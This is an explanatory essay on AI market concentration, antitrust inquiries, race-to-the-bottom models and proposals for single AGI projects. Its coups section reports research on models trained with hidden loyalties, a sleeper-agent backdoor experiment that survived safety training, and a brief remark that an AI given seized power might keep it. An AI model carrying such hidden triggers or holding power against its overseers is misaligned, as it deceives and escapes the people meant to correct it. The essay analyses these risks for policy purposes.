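Google controls more of the AI supply chain, from chips to consumer products, than any other company. It trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, so it doesn't have to pay Nvidia's margin or bid against other companies for data center space. Its advertising profits fund Gemini until Gemini pays for itself.

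A company can also gain power by controlling how users reach AI. Google, whose search monopoly a US court has ruled illegal, has built Gemini into its search page, where people encounter it without choosing to. Gemini also comes with Android phones. Colville counts 29 Google products that the company's assistant can draw on or that steer people towards Google's own services, compared with 18 for Microsoft. If a user asks for a flight to Lisbon, Google's agent might find the dates in Google Calendar and an old booking in Gmail, compare fares on Google Flights and pay with Google Pay. An independent agent would need permission at each step, often from Google.

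Publishers of travel advice can't easily opt out of its use in AI without harming their place in search, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market*. A customer who switches from Gemini to Claude may still be sending money to Google, which owns part of Anthropic and rents it computers.

Much of this is good for the traveller. One request replaces an hour of typing, and an assistant that already knows the dates makes fewer mistakes. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre sceptical of most antitrust intervention, says such integration may improve quality and make transactions cheaper, and the French authority also accepts that users may benefit. The traveller is harmed later, if Google raises the airline's costs or hides a cheaper fare and the traveller has nowhere else to go. That last part is still a forecast,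 since agents send shopping sites less than 5% of their traffic today, though the French authority thinks the share could reach 20% to 25% by 2030.

### Investigations in late 2026

The American inquiries concern chips and the software around them. The Justice Department is asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the website where developers publish and download open-weight models. Officials want to know whether Nvidia could shut others out of the site or use it to tie developers to its own chips and CUDA software. Nvidia says the site will keep working with every make of chip. The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to many chipmakers. The concern is that Arm now competes with these customers in data-centre chips and could use its designs against them. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), a survey for the Center for European Policy Analysis,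 covers both cases.

European officials are also looking at the Hugging Face deal, but they have trouble establishing jurisdiction over it. The EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU sales above €250 million, and Hugging Face's revenue is about $150 million worldwide. Nvidia is challenging in court the EU's review of its earlier purchase of the Israeli start-up Run:ai, which also fell short of the threshold, and a ruling is due in December. If Nvidia wins, European regulators will find it harder to examine the purchase of a small company that controls something widely used.

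The EU's other main instrument is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places special duties on "gatekeepers", platforms that businesses have to go through to reach their customers. *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the European Commission named Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as the first cloud gatekeepers, though neither meets the law's usual size thresholds. The Commission had planned to do this in November, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). The designation gives the companies six months to make it easier for customers to leave, but it isn't a finding that either broke the law. A separate inquiry, open since November 2025, is examining whether the DMA can deal with the practices that hold back competition in cloud computing.

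Several European cases concern the route to the user:

- The Commission is investigating whether Meta unlawfully shut competing AI assistants out of WhatsApp. In June it ordered Meta to give them free access until the case ends, as Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports.
- Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is concerned that Microsoft makes it too difficult for customers to switch business software, writes Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*. AI is a large part of that inquiry, which could give Microsoft "strategic market status" and allow the CMA to set rules for its conduct. Adshead (2026), in *The £1,100 lock-in*, describes the responses, in which even a parish council features.
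- The CMA is also investigating whether Microsoft misled Microsoft 365 customers when it added Copilot and raised prices, by obscuring a cheaper plan without it. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, covers the case, which falls under consumer law.

The Commission has already decided one such matter. On 16 July it told Google to give competing AI services the same access to 11 Android features that Google's own services have.

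Most of these cases are about businesses that existed before the AI boom. None of them challenges the 84% share that three companies hold in agents, and a large share isn't illegal in itself in the United States or Europe. Regulators have to show that a company won or kept its position by unfair means, which usually takes years.

### From market power to political power

The power to overcharge an airline is far short of the power to govern a country, but some writers see government contracts as a link between the two. Hard Reset, a technology newsletter, introduced an interview with AI Now's Sarah West by describing procurement and land deals that tie the US government to a few AI suppliers. If a government couldn't run its offices without one company's models, it would find it hard to punish that company, and the company would find it hard to refuse the government.

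Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the idea much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They start from the fact that seizing power has always taken many people. Somebody has to drive the tanks, run the telephone exchange, collect taxes and arrest the opposition, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow sent troops against the Russian parliament, but an elite unit refused to storm the building and the coup collapsed within days. Officials and engineers can also leak plans or go on strike, so an ambitious leader has to keep many people at least partly content.

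AI that could do those jobs as well as people do would remove this check. A leader could replace a general who refused an order, along with the soldiers who agreed with him. A general strike would lose most of its force if machines did the work. The authors think this could happen even in an established democracy and describe three routes to it.

The first is open loyalty, where the head of a government or company puts AI systems into the army or civil service and has them obey him personally instead of the law. He may do this openly. Each step can look like ordinary efficiency, since officials are supposed to carry out their leaders' instructions anyway.

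Another route is hidden loyalty, in which someone with enough access at a developer trains a model to behave normally but favour one person at critical moments. The army, the police and the ministries then buy the model or something built with it. If AI systems do most of the work of making their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The idea has some experimental support. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. It was much simpler than helping someone take over a state, but it showed that good behaviour in ordinary tests doesn't prove that a model has no hidden instructions.

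The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few people inside a company or government have AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it for strategy, hacking or weapons design before others know it exists. This could happen if AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead of a few months produces an enormous gap in capability.

Concentration matters to a different degree on each route. Exclusive access depends on it directly, because if ten developers had equally capable systems, nobody would have exclusive access. A hidden loyalty does more damage when one company supplies every ministry. Open loyalty depends on concentration least, because a president who wanted obedient systems could demand them from five suppliers as well as from one, although at least one of the five would be more likely to refuse.

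Nobody has staged such a coup, so the case rests on reasoning about what future systems could do. The biggest uncertainty is physical force, because even plotters with an AI that plans brilliantly would need soldiers, or enough armed drones and robots to replace them. Their opponents would have AI too, unless the plotters had kept the best of it for themselves. Davidson discusses the argument at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

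One participant in the online discussion of the paper also warns that people who use AI to take power have to trust it with that power, and can't easily ask other humans to keep watch over it. If the AI had aims of its own, it could keep the power it had seized. On this view, precautions against human plotters also help prevent a takeover by AI.

### The remedies

Antitrust campaigners want authorities to stop more takeovers, including takeovers of small companies that hold an important position. Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate the Hugging Face deal on these grounds. Some campaigners would also separate businesses, for instance by forbidding a cloud company to own shares in the developers that rent its machines. Congress set a precedent in 1906, when it barred American railways from carrying most goods that they produced themselves. Separation removes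 a company's motive to favour its own products, so regulators don't have to catch each instance of favouritism. But it also breaks up combinations that customers like, and is hard to undo.

A milder remedy is interoperability, which requires one company's product to work with another's. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a study by Bostoen and Krämer for the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds the existing EU law surprisingly well suited to this in the near term. The maker of a phone's operating system must let users remove an installed agent that isn't essential, and must give other companies' agents the same access as its own. Bostoen and Krämer think that in some cases it would also have to show users a screen for choosing an agent. The French authority would add a right for users to take their data to a new agent. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a report from Vanderbilt University, extends the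 idea to models. A developer that sells access to its model would have to treat all the businesses building on it alike, as net neutrality rules required broadband companies to treat websites.

Opening platforms to rival AI agents puts privacy at risk, because each company whose agent can read a user's email could lose or misuse it. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, points out that an established company has a commercial reason to exaggerate this danger, though the danger can still be real. She wants regulators to test each objection the company raises and to examine the safeguards it uses for its own assistant. After Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser shops on users' behalf, the Open Markets Institute suggested that an independent body certify agents as secure and that Amazon be required to admit every certified agent on equal terms. Hubbard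 would also hold AI agents to the legal duties that bind a human agent.

Davidson and his co-authors are more concerned with who can give a model its instructions. They want developers to publish the rules their models follow and to train the models to refuse to help anyone, including the company's own executives, take power illegally. Outside auditors would check the models for hidden loyalties. Developers would record how their staff use the strongest systems. They would also share important capabilities with several parties, so that no small group has sole access to them. Governments would buy from more than one supplier.

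Neither programme can replace the other. Splitting Google into five companies would not stop an engineer at one of them from planting a hidden loyalty in a model, and a model that would never help with a coup could still recommend the more expensive flight.

### The replies: size and supervision

The most common reply is that only huge companies can pay for AI development. No collection of small firms could sign supply contracts as large as Anthropic's. Breaking up the leaders might leave nobody able to build the next generation of models, or leave the field to China.

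The reply is right that a frontier developer has to be big to cover the cost, but that doesn't mean the same company has to own the phone, the search engine and the payment system as well. OpenAI and Anthropic raised the money without owning any of those. Much of it came from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, however, so a ban on such investments would probably have slowed both companies down. It would also hurt future newcomers more than Google, which can pay from its own profits. Interoperability and equal access rules are safer in this respect because they don't block these investments.

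ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* makes a different complaint, that rules designed around Big Tech could soon be out of date if AI changes who stands between businesses and customers. The French figures partly support this, since two of the three leading agent makers aren't traditional gatekeepers. Kaltheuner and Saari, who want a much more active policy, also accept that the market is changing. But the sensible response would be to extend the rules to OpenAI and Anthropic if they start to behave like gatekeepers.

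The other main reply is that safety is easier to regulate when there are few companies. A regulator can get to know five companies well, place inspectors in their offices and telephone their chief executives when something goes wrong, but it couldn't do that with five hundred. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents from the summer of 2026, the EU was expected to open inquiries into both, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026). Officials knew which companies to question, but they might never have heard of the incidents if the same systems had been running on thousands of private machines.

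This is the better of the two replies, but companies aren't necessarily open just because there are few of them. Officials knew about those incidents largely because the companies disclosed them, and the leading developers keep most of their methods secret. A company that a government depends on can also bargain over how closely the government inspects it. Supervision works when the law lets inspectors enter companies' premises and impose penalties, and such a law is easier to enforce when there are few companies.

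Davidson and his co-authors urge care about who supervises AI companies, because five companies that answer to one government are easy to inspect but also easy for a president to take over. They therefore want courts, legislatures, outside auditors and competing developers to be able to see what the strongest systems are doing, and wouldn't be satisfied with a regulator who reports only to the head of government.

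## The view that rivalry between developers is the danger

Several researchers who model AI races think developers are careless mainly because they have rivals. A developer with a competitor close behind may feel it has to take more risks, even if everyone who works there would prefer to be cautious. If they are right, breaking up the largest AI companies, or helping newcomers compete with them, would make AI more dangerous.

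Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time, and a developer that spends an extra two months on it may lose customers to one that doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this trade-off and adds that governments may face it too if they think other countries aren't taking comparable precautions. When each developer shortens its tests because the others might, the result is a race to the bottom. A company without rivals wouldn't face this pressure, though the impatient shareholders Amy Webb describes could still hurry it.

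### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this argument into a short mathematical model. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper as a technical report, and a journal version followed in 2016.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the team prefers its own safe win to a rival's. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

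Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by dropping its own safety just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to the second team, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. So the second team gains by undercutting unless

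s − d ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race, so it chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is more than 1.

When the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, a leader that chooses a safety level of 0.7 will lose, because the second team can win by going just below 0.5. Winning that way is worth about 0.5 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.35. To stay in front, the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.4. The second team would then have to go down to 0.2 to win, which would gain it nothing, since letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to it. The leader therefore wins with a 60% chance of disaster, although both teams would have preferred a safer result.

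Adding teams tends to bring the front-runners closer together. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that the leader of n teams is more than d ahead is (1 − d)ⁿ. Averaging the leader's safety over all the possible leads gives

expected safety = (1 − (1 − e)ⁿ⁺¹) / (e(n + 1))

and the risk of disaster is 1 minus this. Armstrong and colleagues give a more general formula, in which capability can range from 0 to any number µ. Setting µ to 1 turns their formula into this one.

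They plotted curves for two and five teams. The following figures, which they didn't print, come from putting other numbers into the formula. At an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 67% for two teams and 90% for nine. At an enmity of 0.2, it is 19% for two teams and 55% for nine.

Nine developers with similar aims, or even thirteen, therefore pose less risk than two hostile ones. This advantage is fragile, because with nine developers it disappears once the enmity among them passes about 0.29. The number of developers still matters, since at low enmity the risk nearly triples when the number rises from two to nine.

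This gives the cross-purposes argument a precise form, since different goals raise e. But e can also be high among developers with the same goals. If two companies care only about profit and the winner takes the whole market, the loser gets nothing from the winner's success, so e is 1. A government that expects a hostile power to use AI against it might also have an e of 1. Sharing the profits would lower e for the two companies but not for the government.

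These percentages depend on the assumption that a team with no precautions can make up the largest possible gap in skill, so they are not forecasts. If capability ranged from 0 to 2 instead, skill would matter more, and the risk for two fully hostile teams would fall from 67% to 42%. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards technical approaches in which skipping precautions gives a team very little advantage.

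### What the teams know about one another

The paper's most surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model three times: for teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own; for teams that know only their own; and for teams that know everyone's. Putting the same four cases into their three formulas, again with capability between 0 and 1, gives these risks of disaster:

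| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 9 | 1 | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 44% | 65% | 55% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor how close their rivals are, because they have less reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is right behind it.

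Teams that know only their own capability are worse off than fully informed ones when enmity is low, as the bottom two rows show. This can reverse when capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then take risks, and they rarely win. Adding teams then reduces the risk, because the winner of a larger field is even less likely to be weak.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard powerful AI would be to build or which route would lead there. Developers now publish test scores with almost every release, so they know much more about where they stand. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states racing to field a dangerous military technology, and find that learning about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the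 risk. A state that finds itself far ahead of or behind its rival has less reason to hurry than one that finds itself level. Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

### Does safety always cost speed?

In the model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. But if careful work made a product more reliable and customers paid for that reliability, a developer might gain by being careful, and the race to the bottom might never start.

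In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, looked at why other industries that value speed mostly avoid such races. Their best explanation is that a careless drug company loses money through regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and many of the people it could harm aren't customers. A catastrophe might also cost far more than any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would be too weak for the size of the danger. A good liability law would put AI companies under pressures closer to those on drug companies, but it would work better for ordinary harms than for the disasters in the Armstrong model.

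### One winner, or many products

In the model, the race also ends when one developer succeeds. Askell and colleagues doubted that being first is always valuable, since a later entrant can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. AI development may have no end point, and companies may have to keep working to hold a lead. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can even make companies too slow. If going first brings an advantage, companies may release too early, but if they can learn from a rival's experience, each may wait for another to take the risk.

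In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Mattias Polborn, an economist at Vanderbilt University, drops the assumption of a single winner. In his model, every developer ends up with a product, and the least restrained product determines whether there is a catastrophe. A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one loses ground without making anybody safer, so all of them loosen their restrictions to the same level. A developer with no rivals would be more careful, but where developers do compete, the model favours large numbers of them, and two is the worst number.

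Adding competitors can reduce the danger, because a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. The gain from it is proportional to (N − 1)/N² for N competitors, which is 0.25 for two and about 0.10 for nine. This works only if developers fear catastrophe more than they value winning. If they value winning more, Polborn's formula makes three competitors more dangerous than two.

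A later paper that Polborn co-wrote points the other way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each additional firm shifts more of the industry's resources towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by somebody else, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This would explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

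The two papers fit different markets. Today's chatbot market looks more like Polborn's first model, because several developers sell similar products and customers can switch between them. A race to automate AI research could be closer to the second, if the first developer to succeed pulled far ahead.

Another recent model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), estimates how much adding competitors raises the risk of catastrophe. It follows developers from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when three developers race at full speed, a figure he took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With everything else unchanged, the model gives 53% for two developers and 81% for four or five. When he assumes 25% for three developers instead, a speed limit that applies to all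 of them still reduces the risk to about 4%.

In Gan's explanation, a developer that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds, and it improves its chance of winning the market. Three developers acting together would accept a month's delay for a small reduction in danger, but each acting alone would demand a reduction 33 times as large. Most of that difference comes from competition for the market.

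Restraint by one developer doesn't achieve much in Gan's model. If one of the three developers almost stops its research on new capabilities, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

### Rivals who meet again

Each team in the Armstrong model chooses how careful to be only once, but real developers release a new model every few months and can respond to what the others did last time. Askell and colleagues therefore ask when companies would keep to a shared standard of care while competing on everything else.

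They compare four outcomes for a company. Call the payoff a if both it and its rival are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless. If p is the chance that the rival will be careful, the company should be careful when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose two companies each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and its careless rival gets 4. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Now suppose that customers desert a company that is less careful than its rival, which reduces the 4 to 2. Each company now does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful, so trust between them has become useful even though neither is more virtuous than before.

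Their five conditions for cooperation follow from the inequality. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot when everyone is careful, lose little by being the only careful one, gain little by cheating, and lose a lot when nobody is careful. Repeated interaction improves several of these conditions at once, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. This benefit shrinks if AI progress becomes so fast that a single round decides the outcome.

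Askell and colleagues also cite American nuclear power as an industry that cooperated with some success. Its companies inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, possibly because the government's nuclear regulator can punish companies that ignore the institute.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, models two rival firms that watch each other over time. In the model, a disaster would end both firms' profits for good. If the danger is low compared with the profits from going further, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. If the danger is high, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seemed to be in the second position in January 2026.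 He said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause.

Firms can stop together only if each quickly sees that the other has stopped. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until there is a disaster. The same may happen if each firm thinks the other is probably a fanatic that will never stop. When trust is middling, somewhat better monitoring can backfire, because it tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

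In their later model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger is high enough, the leader pauses at a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, until that research or its rival catches up. When the danger is moderate, firms can settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what they expect of each other. Restraint is harder if firms can hide unreleased models, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

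Information about rivals therefore helps in this model, whereas it usually hurts in the Armstrong model. In a single round, a team that knows a rival's strength learns only how hard it must compete. Over many rounds, it can also see whether the rival is keeping an agreement. Today's developers are closer to the second case. This matters for the proposal to slow AI development that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in September 2026, because each company would need to know what the others have in their laboratories.

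In some models, greater danger doesn't lead to restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of each side's calculation because both would suffer it whichever of them caused it, so only the fear of coming second affects its decision. That reasoning is sound if the rival will continue regardless. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model behave differently because a firm that stops can persuade its rival to stop too.

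### A single project

If rivalry is the danger, the most direct remedy is to have fewer rivals. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge, and that joint projects would also reduce enmity. In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted by Askell and colleagues). The weakness of the promise is that OpenAI would decide for itself whether another project qualified.

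The Armstrong model predicts complete safety when there is only one team, because that team has no rivals to outrun. This is too optimistic, because it assumes that a team without rivals takes every precaution and that the precautions work. The Soviet nuclear power industry had no domestic competitors, but one of its reactors still exploded at Chernobyl.

Some proposals would put governments in charge. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) compares four arrangements: regulated private companies, an American government project, a global project led by the United Nations, and a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. The series is unfinished, and Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue it. *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favors the coalition. A monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with AI systems that have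 the wrong aims. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also lists drawbacks: more bureaucracy could lead to incompetence or let competitors get ahead, and a coalition would be less likely than a UN project to include China, whose absence could bring back the race.

The Armstrong formula shows how much that last point matters. Suppose nine developers with an enmity of 0.2 merged into two projects, one for each bloc. If their enmity stayed at 0.2, the risk would fall from 55% to 19%. If national control raised their enmity to 1, the risk would instead rise to 67%. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an American race to build superintelligence would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over AI, and damage to liberal democracy. They also think the United States and China have a trust problem that racing could make worse.

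A public project could instead compete with the private ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized countries build frontier models together, partly to protect their sovereignty. This would add another developer, and in the Armstrong model, adding a third team to two hostile ones raises the risk from 67% to 75%. But every team in that model will cut corners to win, which a public project need not do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that puts safety ahead of speed could encourage private developers to be more careful too. The project would have to stay cautious while falling behind, which voters and ministers might not tolerate for long.

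The main objection to a single project is that it concentrates power further. It would deliberately create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned about in *AI-Enabled Coups*. No rival developer could examine its models for hidden loyalties, and a government that distrusted those models would have no other supplier. The essay *Should there be just one western AGI project?* concludes, though very tentatively, that centralising is "probably net bad" for this reason.

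Supporters of a single project have suggested safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends special internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development, and advance plans for an attempt by insiders to seize power. These would help against a rogue manager, but much less against the head of the project or of the government behind it, to whom the auditors presumably report. If several governments shared control of an international project, plotters would need more than one of them to cooperate or fail to notice, though sharing control would also slow every other decision.

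Two other remedies would reduce rivalry while leaving several developers in place. In Gan's model, if every developer immediately publishes each discovery about capabilities, nobody can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have agreed on. Gan accepts that in practice publication comes late, that companies would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the results. People who wanted to misuse the results would read them too.

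Developers could also share profits, so that each gained from the others' success. In the Armstrong model, if profit sharing lowered the enmity between two hostile companies from 1 to 0.2, the risk would fall from 67% to 19%, and neither company would control the only advanced AI. Customers might pay higher prices, though, because companies that share profits have little reason to undercut each other.

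## The view that open competition already protects the public

A rival ready to undercut everyone else is a danger in models of AI races, but it also protects customers, because a company that overcharges or falls behind will lose them. Some economists, trade groups and technology companies think this protection already works well enough in AI, and that breaking up the leaders or merging them would make things worse. They also point to open-weight models, which spread the technology beyond the companies that made it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can even make developers more careful, but he also wants new laws.

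### Many models and restless customers

The fullest recent statement of this view is *Generative AI* (2026), which the consultancy RBB Economics wrote for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association. RBB finds the evidence up to October 2026 "consistent with effective competition" and prefers vigilance to broad rules made in advance. Elsewhere, CCIA argues that a company strong in one layer of the industry, such as chips or models, still faces pressure from the other layers. For instance, a start-up that sells legal software can switch from Claude to Gemini to answer its customers' questions, so neither developer can raise its price very far.

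CCIA's main figures appear in Jones (2026), *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*. In 2025, 28 firms launched more than 90 models. The top place on a well-known coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months. About 78% of companies use models from at least two families, and 59% use three or more. Start-ups earned about 63% of the revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen sharply.

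The figures on customers are the most persuasive, because a company that already uses three families of models can easily drop one. The leaderboard figure is weaker, since first place could change hands 13 times among just three companies. Many of the successful start-ups rent their models from the leading developers, so part of their revenue goes to the companies they are supposed to be challenging.

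CCIA's most striking figure is the fall in the three largest American developers' share of usage on a gateway, a service that lets programmers reach many developers' models through one account. Their share fell from about 72% to 29% in the year to June 2026. But gateway users are the people most inclined to shop around, and the figure measures usage, not revenue. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on the gateway OpenRouter, found that cheap open models handled large volumes of low-value work while OpenAI and Anthropic kept the expensive work. Even drastic price differences didn't move all of the demand. A developer could therefore lose most of its share of usage but much less of its share of revenue.

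The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has less of a stake in the answer and partly agrees with CCIA. Its report *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and few kept that position for more than a few months. Yet the OECD calls the wider risks to competition "real, persistent and expected to intensify", because far fewer companies control chips, cloud computing and data than develop models. It also warns that AI agents use so much more computing per task that a customer's bill can rise while prices fall.

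Comparing AI with web browsers gives evidence for and against this view. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026) observe in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* that most people settled for whichever browser came with the computer, but they use several AI products at once. That makes it less likely that one company will take the whole market. But showing one more web page costs a browser maker almost nothing, while each AI answer costs money to produce. This favours companies that own their computers or can cover losses with profits from another business, and Google does both.

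Defenders of the market also see less harm in the cloud companies' stakes in developers. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, describes these deals as an efficient division of labour in which the cloud companies supply money and machines and the developers supply expertise. His case is stronger because developers usually deal with several cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, can use the competition between Amazon and Google to seek better terms when it needs more capacity, though it has much less room to bargain over capacity it has already promised to pay for.

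### What large companies pay for

While CCIA stresses the number of competitors, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, stresses how much the biggest ones can spend. In *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), ITIF reports that Amazon, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft spent $227 billion on research and development in 2024, more than the US government's entire non-defence research budget. The comparison overstates the companies' research spending, because their figure includes a great deal of ordinary product development.

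ITIF's better point is that American companies can be patient with long-term investments. Alphabet's experimental division reported a quarterly loss of $859 million in 2016 on projects such as driverless cars and internet balloons, and Alphabet's shares rose 6% after the announcement. Amazon kept its devices business going even though it lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. These cases count against Amy Webb's claim that shareholders leave American companies no time for long-term work, but they don't address her complaint that the public has no say in which long-term work the companies choose.

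Other people also benefit from this spending. Google and Meta gave away the frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch, which saved thousands of organisations from writing their own, and Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predicted protein structures for free. Former Alphabet employees founded 14 of the top 50 AI start-ups, which had raised $14.7 billion by October 2024. ITIF concludes that the United States should strengthen its large technology companies, because smaller ones can't compete with state-backed Chinese firms.

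All five companies that ITIF praises give it money. *Our Supporters*, its list of donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, also includes Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX. The donations don't make the report's figures wrong, but the report lists benefits without weighing them against the drawbacks. It also doesn't show that milder remedies would put those benefits at risk. For example, Google could keep publishing research even if it had to let a competitor's agent read a user's calendar.

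The ITIF and CCIA positions are also not easy to reconcile. If only companies with tens of billions of dollars can do frontier research, a start-up can't put much competitive pressure on them at the frontier, however well it does in applications. The two positions are most compatible if a few giants compete hard with one another and fund newcomers such as Anthropic, which is roughly what has happened.

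### What people can do with downloaded weights

A closed model stays on its developer's computers, or on a cloud company's. The customer sends a request and gets an answer, and the developer can refuse the request, raise the price or retire the model. An open-weight model is a file of numbers that the user keeps. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to anyone. The hospital can also fine-tune the model, by training it further on the hospital's own examples, and keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt.

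The file seldom comes with the training data, so the user can't rebuild the model or check what it learned from. Nobody can tell why the model gave a particular answer just by reading the numbers in the file. The user also needs enough computers to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 35 processors just to store the model.

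Most people who want a model that size rent it from a hosting company, and any host can offer it. This is the kind of competition economists like, with many sellers of the same product, although the product may differ somewhat from host to host. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six open models at competing hosts and found that the more expensive hosts were faster but not reliably better. One host's copy performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. Customers can switch hosts easily, but they have to run their own tests to know when they should.

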